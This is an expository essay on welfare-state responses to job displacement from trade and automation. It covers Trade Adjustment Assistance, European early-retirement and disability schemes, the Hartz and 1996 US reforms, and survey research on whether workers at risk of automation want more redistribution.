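Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962 as part of a bargain. President Kennedy wanted authority to negotiate large tariff cuts, and the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, supported him in return for help for workers who lost their jobs as a result. No workers qualified until 1969, because they had to show that a tariff concession had caused the rise in imports and that those imports were the main reason for their lay-off. Congress relaxed these rules in 1974, and the programme grew quickly until cuts in 1981.

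In its later form, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme paid for training, job-search help and income support while workers trained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*. Workers had to petition the Labor Department as a group, and the department decided whether foreign competition had cost them their jobs. In one recent year, three-quarters of beneficiaries came from manufacturing and their median age was 51, according to the Progressive Policy Institute.

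Evaluations of the programme disagree. A government-funded study by the research firm Mathematica, published in 2012, compared participants with similar people on unemployment insurance and found that the participants were still earning less four years later. That comparison may be unfair, since people whose industry is shrinking have worse prospects to begin with. The economist Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison by using the fact that some Labor Department investigators approved more petitions than others, so whether workers got help depended partly on who handled their case. Workers who got it earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Training seems to have helped the people it reached, but Autor and colleagues' figures show that it reached few of those who lost income.

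Congress last renewed the programme in 2015, together with trade promotion authority, which lets a president submit trade agreements for a vote without amendments. That authority expired in July 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). That summer, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House committee responsible for trade could not agree on conditions for renewing the assistance (Roll Call, *Democrats, Republicans take recess as workers' trade aid shrinks*, 2021). With no major trade agreement to pass, supporters of free trade probably had less reason to back the assistance in exchange for votes.

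The programme lapsed at the end of June 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2022) immediately had to stop ruling on petitions. Workers it had already approved could keep their benefits, so spending declined gradually, but newly displaced workers lost the entitlement at once. By then, governments had turned to limiting imports, including through new American tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018.

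A bill to revive the programme reached the House in March 2026 with 29 sponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists no progress beyond the bill's referral to committee. The Independent Media Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Bring Back Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2026), a pro-union opinion piece, describes laid-off iron miners in Minnesota who had to manage without the programme.

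### Why automation has no equivalent

Trade agreements give the likely losers some bargaining power, because a president needs votes in Congress to get one approved and members from exposed districts can ask for compensation in return. A company needs no such vote to install a robot or replace its translators with software, so the workers who lose their jobs have no approval to withhold in exchange for compensation.

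Responsibility for job losses is also clearer with trade than with automation. A government that lowers a tariff harms identifiable industries, so their workers can reasonably ask it for compensation, whereas most automation results from many private decisions. Foreign competitors are easier to blame than machines, and American voters have reacted more strongly to jobs lost to foreign competition than to other job losses.

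Eligibility would also be harder to decide for automation than for trade. In trade cases, investigators can check whether imports of a product have risen or a plant has moved to Mexico. But a firm that buys machines may grow and hire, while competitors that bought none lose customers and close. A fund that helped only people whose employer had automated would miss the workers laid off by those competitors.

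Congress responded to automation in 1962 with general training for unemployed people, however they had lost their jobs. There is a good case for that approach, because people who lose similar jobs need the same help whether they were displaced by machines or imports. The European Union has moved in this direction. In 2006 it set up a fund for workers displaced by globalization, and in 2021 it opened the fund to those who lose their jobs in any large restructuring, including one caused by automation. Normally at least 200 workers must be affected. The fund pays for training and job-search help, while each country remains responsible for ordinary unemployment benefits.

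## Rising claims and stricter rules since the 1970s

From the 1970s, most displaced industrial workers in rich countries relied on ordinary unemployment insurance, disability benefits and pensions rather than a special fund. Claims rose under existing rules, so spending grew even where parliaments had not voted to increase it. Governments then tried to contain the cost by tightening the rules, often ten or twenty years after the factories had closed. By then, ageing populations, slow growth and public debt were also pushing them to cut spending, so it is hard to say how much of the tightening was due to displacement.

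### Early retirement and disability benefits

In the early 1960s, more than 70% of men in their early sixties were in the labour force in each of the main western European economies. By the mid-1990s, the figure was below 20% in Belgium, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and about 35% in Germany. Some men left because they wanted to stop working and had pensions that let them, but many others left because their employers were cutting staff.

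In Germany, people who had been unemployed for a year could draw a pension at 60. A firm that wanted to shrink could dismiss workers at 59, top up their unemployment benefit for a year, and leave the pension fund to support them from then on. In the 1980s the government extended unemployment insurance for older workers to as long as 32 months, so firms could dismiss workers at about 57. In 1995, after much of East German industry had closed, nearly 300,000 people began drawing this kind of pension. The firm avoided a fight with its union, the older workers got a secure income, and everyone who paid social contributions shared the cost. Ebbinghaus writes in *Reforming Early Retirement in Europe, Japan and the USA* that governments, employers and unions once regarded this as a peaceful answer to restructuring and mass unemployment. Ebbinghaus's *When Labour and Capital Collude* reports that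 early retirement emerged in every postwar industrial economy, though its extent varied a good deal.

France expanded its welfare state by law as well as through rising claims. *The Evolution of Early Retirement* (Mares 2011) uses game theory to explain policy in both countries, and one of its French cases is an ordinance of March 1982. A new Socialist government used the ordinance to lower the normal pension age from 65 to 60 for people with long contribution records, hoping to free jobs for the young, much as Townsend had in the 1930s. By the mid-1980s, around 700,000 people were also in separate French pre-retirement schemes.

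Economists usually blame early retirement on benefit rules that made it unprofitable to keep working. *Structural Changes in the Labor Market and the Rise of Early Retirement* (Batyra, Pierrard and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of France and Germany to add two causes. Workers had lost bargaining power, and the labour market had become worse at matching unemployed people with vacancies. These explanations are compatible, since workers who struggle to find suitable jobs have more reason to take a generous pension.

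Dutch firms made similar use of disability insurance. The scheme, which started in 1967, covered any illness or injury, whether or not work had caused it. It paid 80% of the previous wage and could last until pension age, whereas unemployment insurance ran out much sooner. Officials could also award a full benefit to partly disabled people who had little chance of finding a job. The number of recipients rose from about 200,000 in 1970 to more than 650,000 in 1980 and about 900,000 in the early 1990s, in a country of 15 million people. Estimates of the share of new awards that were disguised unemployment range from roughly a tenth to around half.

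In Britain the number of working-age people on incapacity benefits rose from about 750,000 in the late 1970s to more than 2.5 million in the early 2000s. Illness alone can't explain the rise, because people were living longer and the claims were concentrated in former mining and heavy industrial areas. In parts of South Wales and County Durham, about one working-age man in five was claiming. Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill estimated that about a million of the claimants would probably have had jobs if they had lived where work was plentiful. They did not mean that these people were faking illness. A former miner with a bad back might find a desk job in Surrey, but Merthyr Tydfil had few. Incapacity benefit also paid more than unemployment benefit and did not require a job search.

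All these countries later made it harder to leave work early on benefits. Germany raised the age for its unemployment pension from 1997 and began to reduce pensions by 3.6% for each year that people drew them early. The Netherlands cut its disability benefit to 70% of wages in 1985, re-examined existing recipients from 1993, and in 2006 introduced a scheme that excludes people who have lost less than 35% of their earning capacity. Britain introduced stricter medical tests in 1995 and again in 2008. More older people now work, but not everyone who lost access to these benefits found a job. Heisig finds in *Late-career Risks in Changing Welfare States* that the German changes hurt older workers whose careers ended because of ill health or involuntary job loss.

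### Robots and American disability claims

In the United States, disability payments rose in areas that lost jobs to Chinese imports. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) finds that robots, by contrast, reduced disability payments between 2004 and 2016.

Altindag and colleagues used confidential records of applications to Social Security Disability Insurance in 557 commuting zones. Applications measure demand better than awards, which also depend on how strictly officials judge each case. They measured each zone's exposure to robots much as Autor and colleagues had measured exposure to Chinese imports. To exclude local reasons for buying robots, they used an instrument that combined European industries' robot adoption between 1994 and 2004 with each American zone's mix of industries in 1970.

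One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced yearly applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, and by about 13 per 100,000 among those aged 55 to 64. Exposure in the average zone rose by 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies 19 fewer applications a year per 100,000 working-age residents, or about 35,000 fewer across the whole sample. The proportional effect is small. In another version of the analysis, each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced applications by about 0.75%, so the average zone's increase would have lowered them by a little under 2%.

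Altindag and colleagues value the missing applications at about $3.4 billion a year in future disability and medical benefits, with a margin of error from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. They multiplied the 35,000 applications by an expected cost of $97,600 each. That cost comes from research on people who applied because of the recession that began in 2007, 42% of whom received an award. Nobody knows whether the people who would have applied if not for robots would have received awards at the same rate.

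Robots may have reduced claims by taking over heavy and dangerous tasks. Other researchers have found fewer work injuries where American and German firms installed robots, although Norwegian factories that installed them had more sick leave. Robots may also have helped some plants stay in business and keep older workers. Employment did not fall in the exposed zones over the whole period, and among people aged 55 to 64 it rose by about 0.28 percentage points for each extra robot per 1,000 workers. This could explain the contrast with trade, since a car plant that buys robots usually stays open, while a furniture plant that loses its customers to imports may close.

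The result depends heavily on one industry. Car makers installed 81% of the new American robots in these years, and the design's nineteen industry shocks are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Anything else that happened to car-making areas could therefore distort the estimate. Altindag and colleagues checked for this by controlling for changes in car employment and by letting areas with different amounts of car making follow separate trends, and the estimate hardly changed. They also found a decline using a measure based on routine jobs, which is reassuring because that measure uses different data and a different instrument.

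The timing is a bigger reason for caution. Applications decline in every comparison that ends in 2015 or later, when the labour market was recovering, but not when the comparison ends in 2013. Robots reduced employment in the early part of the sample. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens to disability claims when machines cause large job losses.

### How far benefits softened the effect of robots

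In Europe, unemployed people and low earners automatically received more support as robots spread. *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much this extra support protected household incomes in 14 countries between 2006 and 2018.

They divided each country's workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education. Groups with exposure to robots one standard deviation higher had hourly wages about 4% lower and an employment rate about 2 percentage points lower, though the employment estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. They then fed these losses into a computer model of each country's tax and benefit rules and compared actual incomes in 2018 with what incomes would have been if robot use had stayed at its 2006 level.

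In Germany, robots raised inequality in household incomes before taxes and benefits by 3.7%, as measured by the Gini index. Benefits lowered it by 3.9% and taxes by 0.2%, so inequality in disposable income was almost unchanged. Robots did not raise inequality in disposable income by more than about 1.5% in any country. Benefits accounted for nearly all of the offset in most of western Europe, but for less of it in most eastern countries. Project Untangled, the research programme behind the study, attributes the larger rises in inequality in these years to other causes, including policy choices that limited redistribution.

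A small effect on inequality does not mean that displaced workers got their income back. When wages fall, the gap between workers and pensioners narrows, so measured inequality falls even though nobody is better off. The simulation also leaves out profits, which robots may have increased for people at the top.

Doorley and colleagues repeated the exercise with the tax and benefit rules of 2006 and got much the same result in most countries. The older rules would have cushioned the losses noticeably better in Belgium, Romania and Slovakia, and somewhat worse in Germany. The comparison doesn't capture Germany's biggest cut in unemployment benefits, which took effect in 2005. The protection came from laws that already existed, and they write that they know of no government in these countries that changed taxes or benefits in direct response to automation.

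American states set their own unemployment benefits, so their effects can be compared within one country. The IMF working paper *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo, 2024) compares states from 2000 to 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.6 percentage points and hourly wages by about 0.8%. In states with above-average benefits, measured by the maximum weekly payment times the maximum number of weeks, the fall in wages was about two-thirds smaller, but the fall in employment was the same.

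Brollo suggests that better benefits gave people time to find a job that suited their skills instead of taking the first one available. The difference was concentrated among workers without a degree, who depend on these benefits most, which fits that explanation. But states with generous unemployment insurance also tend to have stronger unions and higher minimum wages, which could have kept wages up on their own. Robots also raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, and unemployment insurance did not prevent this. The increase disappeared in states that paid more generous cash assistance to poor families, perhaps because that assistance reaches people whose insurance has run out.

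### Whether welfare states really shrank

In the 1990s many scholars thought that rich countries had barely cut their welfare states, despite high unemployment and conservative governments. Paul Pierson gave the best-known explanation, and his edited volume *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (2001) collected work on it by other political scientists. Large programmes create their own defenders, because pensioners, patients and public employees have a lot to lose from a cut, while each taxpayer gains only a little. Voters also punish politicians for losses more than they reward them for gains. Politicians therefore avoid, delay or disguise cuts, and benefits can outlast the unions and parties that fought for them.

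If Pierson is right, deindustrialization need not lead to retrenchment, even though it reduces the number of organized workers. But his mechanism should protect pensions better than unemployment benefits. Nearly everyone hopes to draw a pension, whereas unemployed people are a small group whose members change constantly, and most would rather find a job than campaign for a better benefit.

Public opinion may also protect benefits, even without an organized lobby. Brooks and Manza (2004), in *Welfare State Persistence in OECD Democracies*, studied 12 countries between 1980 and 2000 and found that voters' preferences affected social spending more than economic and demographic pressures did.

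Pierson's original evidence, like Brooks and Manza's, came largely from spending, which can rise while benefits fall. His critics looked at the benefits a typical worker was legally entitled to. Allan and Scruggs calculated after-tax replacement rates for unemployment and sickness in 18 countries from 1975 to 1999. By 1999 the unemployment rates were at least five percentage points below their peak in 11 countries and more than ten points below it in eight. Sick pay had fallen more than five points from its peak in 11 of the 17 countries that had a national scheme. The table shows some of their replacement rates for unemployment, averaged across a single worker and a one-earner couple with two children.

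| Country | 1975 | Peak (year) | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 62.5% | 62.5% (1975) | 32% |
| Ireland | 61.5% | 72% (1979) | 42.5% |
| Denmark | 69% | 84% (1983) | 63.5% |
| Sweden | 79% | 86.5% (1988) | 72.5% |
| United States | 63% | 67.5% (1984) | 57.5% |
| Germany | 69% | 69% (1983) | 65.5% |
| France | 46.5% | 76% (1987) | 71% |
| Norway | 54% | 71% (1982) | 70% |
| Italy | 13% | 46.5% (1999) | 46.5% |

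These cuts were real, and severe in Britain and Ireland. However, a comparison with the peak can only show a fall or no change. The unweighted average of all 18 countries was about 58% in 1975 and 60% in 1999. Benefits became more alike because several generous countries cut them while France, Norway, Italy and others caught up. Many countries have retrenched since the 1980s, but that does not mean the typical unemployed worker had a worse benefit in 1999 than in 1975.

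Korpi and Palme (2003), in *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*, also measured legal rights in 18 countries from 1975 to 1995 and found significant retrenchment in several of them. They go further by treating full employment as part of the postwar bargain. By that standard, a country that lets unemployment rise to 10% has taken something away from its workers, even if it keeps benefits unchanged.

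Both pairs of critics find that the party in power still made a difference, contrary to the view that all governments now faced the same constraints. Under Margaret Thatcher, Britain's unemployment replacement rate fell from 48% to 30% between 1980 and 1989, while the average for the 18 countries rose by one percentage point. In the same decade the American rate fell from 65% to 59%, mostly because benefits became subject to income tax. The American cut supports Pierson on at least one point, since taxing a benefit is much less conspicuous than reducing it.

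Later figures broadly confirm that welfare generosity stopped growing but did not collapse generally. Kenworthy (2024), in *The Good Society*, compares three measures of generosity, all of which rise until the mid-1980s and then level off on average. Public social spending has continued to grow modestly, and spending on old people has grown mostly because there are more of them. Scruggs and Ramalho Tafoya (2022), in *Fifty years of welfare state generosity*, cover 21 countries and find that some of the largest cuts came in those with a reputation for generosity.

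Sweden is the clearest example. Sowula and colleagues report that the generosity of its unemployment insurance fell by about 40% between 1992 and 2019, to slightly below the British level of the early 1980s. The share of the labour force with this insurance fell from 87% in 1998 to 66% in 2019. Between 1992 and 1997, when about 8.7% of the labour force was unemployed, Sweden spent an average of 4.5% of GDP on unemployment benefits, training and job programmes. Between 2008 and 2013, when unemployment was only slightly lower at 7.9%, it spent 1.6%, about a third as much. Swedish pensions also became less generous, but remained better than German or British ones.

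### Germany's Hartz reforms

Until 2005, Germany had two earnings-related benefits for unemployed people. Unemployment insurance replaced 60% of the previous net wage, or 67% for parents, and usually lasted a year, though older workers could receive it for up to 32 months. When it ran out, people whose household had little other income moved to unemployment assistance, which paid 53%, or 57% for parents, and could continue until they retired. A skilled worker who lost their job when a steelworks closed could therefore keep receiving a benefit based on their old wage.

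Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens ended this with the last of four laws named after Peter Hartz, the Volkswagen executive who had led the commission behind them. From January 2005 the long-term unemployed received a flat, means-tested payment of €345 a month in western Germany, plus housing costs. They had to accept almost any legal job, and officials could cut their payment if they refused. A separate law limited unemployment insurance to 12 months for most people and 18 months for those aged 55 or over.

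Sowula and colleagues calculate from OECD data that Germany's replacement rate in the second year of unemployment, for a single person who had earned the average wage, fell from 55% in 2004 to 27% in 2005 and 17% in 2011. German unemployment insurance looks stable on the usual six-month measures, but the second year is likely to matter more than the first for someone whose occupation has disappeared.

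Displacement was a distant cause of the reform. The collapse of East German industry after 1990 left high unemployment, and governments paid for much of the adjustment through early retirement and unemployment benefits. This helped push social contributions above 40% of wages, and employers argued that high labour costs discouraged hiring. The cost of this response made the next government less willing to be generous.

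The more immediate pressures were economic and political. The economy hardly grew in 2002 and 2003, about four million people were unemployed, and the budget deficit exceeded the European limit of 3% of GDP. A scandal over false statistics at the national employment office gave Schröder an opportunity for reform in early 2002. He and Britain's Tony Blair had already argued in 1999 that the centre left should make benefits a springboard to work. Ageing had more influence on the 2001 pension reform, which gradually lowers replacement rates, than on the Hartz laws. There is little reason to attribute the reforms to robots. Germany used more of them than any other European country, but the local research that Altindag and colleagues cite finds that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs they replaced.

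### The American welfare reform of 1996

The American law of 1996 had even less to do with displaced industrial workers. It abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a means-tested benefit dating from the Social Security Act that mostly supported single mothers. Anyone who met a state's conditions had a legal right to it, and the federal government paid at least half of whatever it cost. Its replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, created no such right. Each state received a fixed sum every year. These sums totaled $16.5 billion a year, and Congress did not raise them with inflation. Federal money could support most families for only five years in a lifetime, and states had to put a growing share of recipients into work or related activities.

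The number of families receiving the old benefit had risen from 3.8 million in 1989 to about 5 million in 1994, partly because of a recession. But it was already falling when Congress acted, and unemployment was just over 5%. Ageing played no part in the decision, and cost was also a weak reason for it, since the programme took only about 1% of the federal budget.

The sociologist William Julius Wilson proposed that deindustrialization indirectly helped increase the number of welfare claimants. When factories left the big cities, he argued, many men in poor Black neighbourhoods lost jobs that could have supported a family, so fewer couples married and more mothers needed assistance. Even if he is right, the loss of factory jobs does not explain why Congress responded with time limits rather than, say, public jobs.

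Ideas and elections explain that better. Conservative writers had argued since the early 1980s that assistance discouraged work and marriage. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, had promised in 1992 to "end welfare as we know it". He vetoed two Republican bills and signed the third less than three months before the 1996 presidential election. Large majorities of voters favoured work requirements. Race also mattered. States where Black families made up a larger share of recipients tended to adopt stricter rules.

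Before the reform, federal money for cash assistance rose automatically with the number of claimants. The fixed budget that replaced it removed most of the automatic increase in cash support that displaced workers had relied on elsewhere. During the recession that began in 2007, cash assistance grew only from about 1.7 million families to around 2 million, while food stamps, still a legal entitlement, went from 26 million people in 2007 to more than 47 million in 2013. For every 100 poor families with children, 68 received cash assistance in 1996 and only about 21 in 2020.

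### Who kept their protection

Political scientists call people with secure, permanent jobs insiders, and people who are unemployed or in temporary work outsiders. Governments that wanted to save money often protected insiders and cut benefits for outsiders.

Italy had an extreme version of this division long before the cuts. A special fund paid very generous benefits to workers in large plants that laid off many people at once. Everyone else got the ordinary unemployment benefit, which replaced 13% of wages in 1975 and 9% in 1985. Metalworkers who lost their jobs to new machines therefore had good income protection if they worked at a large car plant but almost none if they worked at a small supplier.

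The Hartz reforms left the first year of unemployment insurance nearly intact. Workers with permanent contracts also kept most of their protection against dismissal, while the government made it easier to hire people through agencies or in small jobs with few social rights. In 2008 a new coalition restored up to 24 months of insurance for older workers with long contribution records, but it did nothing comparable for the long-term unemployed.

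Insiders are numerous, vote, and have unions, so Pierson's theory would predict much of this. Fairness is another reason to spare people who already depend on a benefit. Someone who retired at 58 on the promise of a pension can't easily go back to work at 61 if the rules change. But a government that saves money only on future claimants puts the whole burden on people who haven't yet lost their jobs, and who may not know that their protection has shrunk. Insiders displaced after the reform find this out too late, as the older German workers in Heisig's research did.

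### Benefit changes in 2025 and 2026

Britain's latest attempt to cut disability benefits follows the same pattern. About 2.8 million people were out of the labour force because of long-term sickness in 2025. Claims had grown quickly since the pandemic, often for mental illness, so closed mines had little to do with this increase. In March 2025 the Labour government announced savings of about £5 billion a year. More than 120 of its own MPs threatened to rebel. Ministers first promised to spare existing recipients, and in July they dropped the largest cut, which would have made it harder to qualify for a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability. The cut to the means-tested payment for new claimants took effect in April 2026, with exceptions for the most severely ill.

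Sweden loosened some of its unemployment insurance rules and tightened others in October 2025. Eligibility now depends on past income rather than hours worked, which helps some people with irregular jobs. But the benefit, which starts at 80% of previous income up to a ceiling, now falls to 70% after 100 days and 65% after another 100. Germany softened the Hartz system in 2023, but in December 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to bring back tougher penalties, including the loss of the entire payment for people who repeatedly miss appointments.

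The American changes are larger. A tax and budget law that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025 extended the work requirement for food stamps to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. Those who don't work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month can receive food stamps for only three months in three years. The law also requires states to impose an 80-hour rule on many adults who have public health insurance because of their low income, in most cases by January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office expected this rule alone to leave about five million more people without health insurance by 2034.

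Supporters defended the rules as a way to encourage work, and the savings helped pay for tax cuts. The law will affect people who lose their jobs to automation, although neither aim was a response to it. States could previously suspend the food stamp work requirement in areas with too few jobs. Nearly all states can now do so only where unemployment is above 10%. A 58-year-old who loses a warehouse job in a county with 8% unemployment may have three months to find another one before losing food stamps.

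## Whether workers at risk want more redistribution

Stricter benefit rules also affect people who still have jobs but might lose them. These people greatly outnumber the unemployed, and if enough of them wanted better protection, politicians would have a reason to expand welfare states rather than cut them. So the expectation that displacement creates demand for protection depends partly on whether workers whose jobs could be automated want more from the state than other workers do.

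### Income and risk

Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, review several models of why people support redistribution. In the best known, published in 1981, the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard assume that people care only about their present income. In a simple version, the government taxes all income at one rate and pays everybody the same amount, so each person's gain is:

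gain = tax rate × (average income − own income)

In one model of redistribution, the median voter decides the tax rate. If taxes did no economic damage, everyone with a below-average income would want a rate of 100% and everyone with an above-average income would want zero. If taxes discourage work, even people with low incomes want a rate below 100%. Very high incomes pull the average above the median, so the model predicts more redistribution in more unequal countries. The model leaves out the risk of losing a job, so it predicts that a worker who fears a lay-off next year will vote the same way as one with the same income who feels safe.

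Other models add the risk of losing income. Karl Ove Moene and Michael Wallerstein treat benefits as insurance. In their model, if people dislike risk enough, a well-paid worker wants higher benefits than a badly paid one who is equally likely to lose their job. In Torben Iversen and David Soskice's model, everyone is equally likely to be laid off, but workers with specific skills have more trouble finding another job and so want more protection.

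Low income and high risk often affect the same people. Philipp Rehm, Jacob Hacker and Mark Schlesinger argued in 2012 that support for the welfare state depends on how much the two overlap. As with Iversen's risk curve, better-paid people have a selfish reason to side with the poor only if they are insecure too.

To see how much the overlap matters, suppose three groups of equal size earn 20, 40 and 90 when they have work. A flat tax on wages funds a benefit of 15 for people who lose their jobs. At first, the risk of job loss is 20% for the lowest-paid group, 5% for the middle group and 1% for the best-paid group.

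1. On average 8.67% of people are out of work, so benefits cost 0.0867 × 15 = 1.30 per head of the whole population.
2. Wages per head are (0.80 × 20 + 0.95 × 40 + 0.99 × 90) ÷ 3 = 47.7.
3. The tax rate must be 1.30 ÷ 47.7, or 2.73%.
4. The middle group receives an average of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 in benefits and pays 0.0273 × 0.95 × 40 = 1.04 in tax, so it loses 0.29 a head.

If the risks are instead 9%, 9% and 8%, the average is the same, so benefits still cost 1.30 per head. Wages per head fall to 45.8 because more well-paid workers are unemployed, so the tax rate rises to 2.84%. The middle group now receives 0.09 × 15 = 1.35 and pays 0.0284 × 0.91 × 40 = 1.03, a gain of 0.32 per head.

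| Wage | Risk, first case | Average gain | Risk, second case | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | +2.56 | 9% | +0.83 |
| 40 | 5% | −0.29 | 9% | +0.32 |
| 90 | 1% | −2.28 | 8% | −1.15 |

Total unemployment and the benefit are the same in both cases, but the middle group, whose votes decide the majority, loses money in the first case and gains money in the second. Its wage is below the average of 50 in both, so a model based on wages alone would not show this change.

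These averages leave out the value of insurance to people who dislike risk. Economists often represent this dislike by assuming that satisfaction rises more slowly than income, for example as the square root of income. Without benefits, and with no other income for the unemployed, the middle group's average satisfaction in the first case is 0.95 × √40, or 6.01. With benefits it is 0.95 × √38.9 + 0.05 × √15, or 6.12, so the middle group would want the scheme despite losing money on average. In the second case even the best-paid group would want it (8.91 with benefits against 8.73 without). Savings or a partner's wage would make the insurance less valuable, so some of these people might still vote against it.

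### Workers in routine jobs

Thewissen and Rueda tested whether people in routine jobs want more redistribution. Their survey data, like those in the other studies below, predate the spread of generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) from late 2022. These studies therefore usually measured risk with an index of how routine an occupation is. On Thewissen and Rueda's index, office clerks score highest, while general managers and drivers score lowest.

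They matched the index to survey answers from 64,639 people in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the government should take measures to reduce differences in income, and about 65% agreed that it should. Support was about 0.05 points higher among people whose jobs were one standard deviation more routine, which is roughly a quarter of the gap in support between people with half the average income and those with one and a half times the average.

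The effect is small, but it remained under two other measures of automation risk and after controls for trade union membership, political views and the unemployment rate in a person's occupation, though the unemployment control nearly halved it. The effect of automation risk was about twice as large as that of having specific skills, the factor that Iversen and Soskice emphasize. People whose jobs were easy to move abroad wanted slightly less redistribution than others, which fits the insurance models badly because they too had a reason to feel insecure.

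Routine work raised support for redistribution more among people with more income to lose. One extra point on the index raised support by 0.026 points among people with half the average income, and by 0.059 among people with 175% of it. However, people with low incomes mostly favoured redistribution already, so their support had less room to rise. Well-paid routine workers still wanted less redistribution than badly paid ones, but the gap was smaller than among other workers. By the same estimates, an increase in income from half the average to one and a half times the average lowers support by about 0.21 points among general managers and 0.11 among office clerks. Thewissen and Rueda see a possible alliance between well-paid people in routine jobs and badly paid people in other jobs.

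The survey question also measures demand for insurance poorly, because people can want benefits tied to their past wages without wanting more equal incomes.

People also choose their jobs, so their opinions may have come first. Thewissen and Rueda argue that this would make the effect of automation risk look smaller, because cautious people who value public insurance would avoid risky occupations. But it could also make the effect look larger if people who like predictable work also like a protective state. Van Hoorn (2022), in *Automatability of Work and Preferences for Redistribution*, tries to avoid this problem by looking at the jobs of people's partners. People whose partners had more automatable jobs also wanted more redistribution. This is useful evidence, though people choose their partners too, often from similar backgrounds.

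Van Hoorn measured risk differently, by averaging what workers in each occupation had said in 1997 about whether new technology would create or destroy jobs. Using data on more than 170,000 people in up to 32 countries, he found that a one standard deviation increase in risk was associated with about 0.05 standard deviations more support for redistribution, roughly the same as the difference between women and men. People in riskier occupations were also more likely to want the government to support declining industries, which would preserve their jobs.

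### Cash, training and penalties

The European Social Survey, which Thewissen and Rueda had used, asked about more specific policies in 2016. Across 21 countries, support for reducing income differences was 2.4 percentage points higher among people whose automation risk was one standard deviation higher. It was 9.8 points lower among people whose income was one standard deviation higher, and 17.5 points lower among people who were one standard deviation further to the political right. Automation risk therefore mattered much less than income and political position, which usually divide people over the welfare state. Its link with support for redistribution was clearest in countries that spent little on social programmes, perhaps because workers elsewhere already felt better protected.

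The same workers were no more supportive of a universal basic income than others. The survey described this as a payment that would cover essential living costs, replace many other benefits and be funded by taxes. A clerk with a good record of social insurance contributions could easily end up worse off.

Workers at risk did not favour retraining either, at least if it came at the expense of benefits. The survey asked whether the government should spend more on training unemployed people and less on unemployment benefits. Those at higher risk were about 4 percentage points less likely to agree when researchers measured risk by the tasks people do, but a cruder measure based on whole occupations showed no clear difference. Someone who might be out of work next year has good reason to prefer a certain payment to a course that may not lead to a job. But respondents had to choose between the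 two, so their answers do not show that they disliked training itself.

Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, surveyed employed people in 24 OECD countries in autumn 2020. They asked respondents how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to technology within five years, which captures differences within occupations that an index of routine work misses. They asked about each policy separately, so respondents could support both training and better benefits, and most did.

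People who felt most at risk supported compensation and protection about half a standard deviation more than people who felt least at risk. This category combined better unemployment benefits, a universal basic income, shorter working hours and a robot tax (a tax on machines or software that replace workers). They supported spending on education, retraining and digital infrastructure about a tenth of a standard deviation less. People who felt at risk did favour a basic income in this survey, perhaps because the question did not mention giving up other benefits.

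Worry about technology was common at every level of income and education. About 32% of people with higher education thought automation was likely to take their jobs, compared with 38% of people without it. Among people who felt safe, high earners were much less supportive of compensation than low earners, but the difference disappeared among those who felt most at risk. This is close to the second case in the example above, in which people with good wages are also at risk. However, the survey took place during the pandemic, when many people had recently lost work or feared losing it. Generally anxious people may also expect to lose their jobs and want more help, which would exaggerate the link between perceived risk and support for compensation.

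Workers can want more protection for themselves without wanting generous treatment of people who are already unemployed. In *Automation and Public Support for Workfare*, Im and Komp-Leukkunen (2021) studied 2016 survey answers from 4,228 employees in 22 countries, using "workfare" to mean strict conditions on benefits. The survey asked how much benefit unemployed people should lose if they refuse a job with lower pay, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (all of it). Workers in more routine jobs favored slightly larger penalties, by 0.06 points on this scale for each point on an index of routine work.

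A simple insurance model would predict the opposite, since these workers are more likely to face the penalties themselves. Im and Komp-Leukkunen attribute the result to a fear of losing status. Research on careers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain suggests that most routine workers keep their jobs, and that routine occupations shrink mainly because fewer young people enter them. Those who remain may therefore worry less about being laid off than about their work losing value. By supporting penalties, they can distinguish themselves from people they see as below them.

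The pattern varied with the economy. In Spain, where unemployment had risen most over the previous ten years, workers in the most routine jobs scored 0.52 higher on the scale than workers in the least routine ones. In Poland, where unemployment had fallen most, they scored 0.36 lower. Im and Komp-Leukkunen think hard times made the fear of decline worse, but they did not measure that fear directly, and the effect of routine work was no longer distinguishable from zero once they controlled for education. At the least, people at risk of automation did not reliably oppose the stricter rules that governments had introduced.

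### What happens when people learn about automation

Surveys like these show that people at risk hold somewhat different opinions, but not that the risk changed their minds. Experiments can test whether it does by giving information to a random group and comparing its answers with those of a group that didn't get it.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments on automation. Making Americans more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). It also did not make them less hostile to trade and immigration, as Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports, even though Zhang's evidence pointed to automation as the greater danger to jobs. Zhang and Anil Menon later got a similar result using forecasts about AI, according to UC Merced's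 *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) combined a survey in Spain with an experiment that prompted some workers to think about technology at work. Most workers thought new technology was good for their workplace, but a minority was worried. Neither the survey nor the experiment gave much evidence that workers who were at risk or worried wanted more compensation. The worried minority was more likely to want the government to slow technological change, which few workers overall supported.

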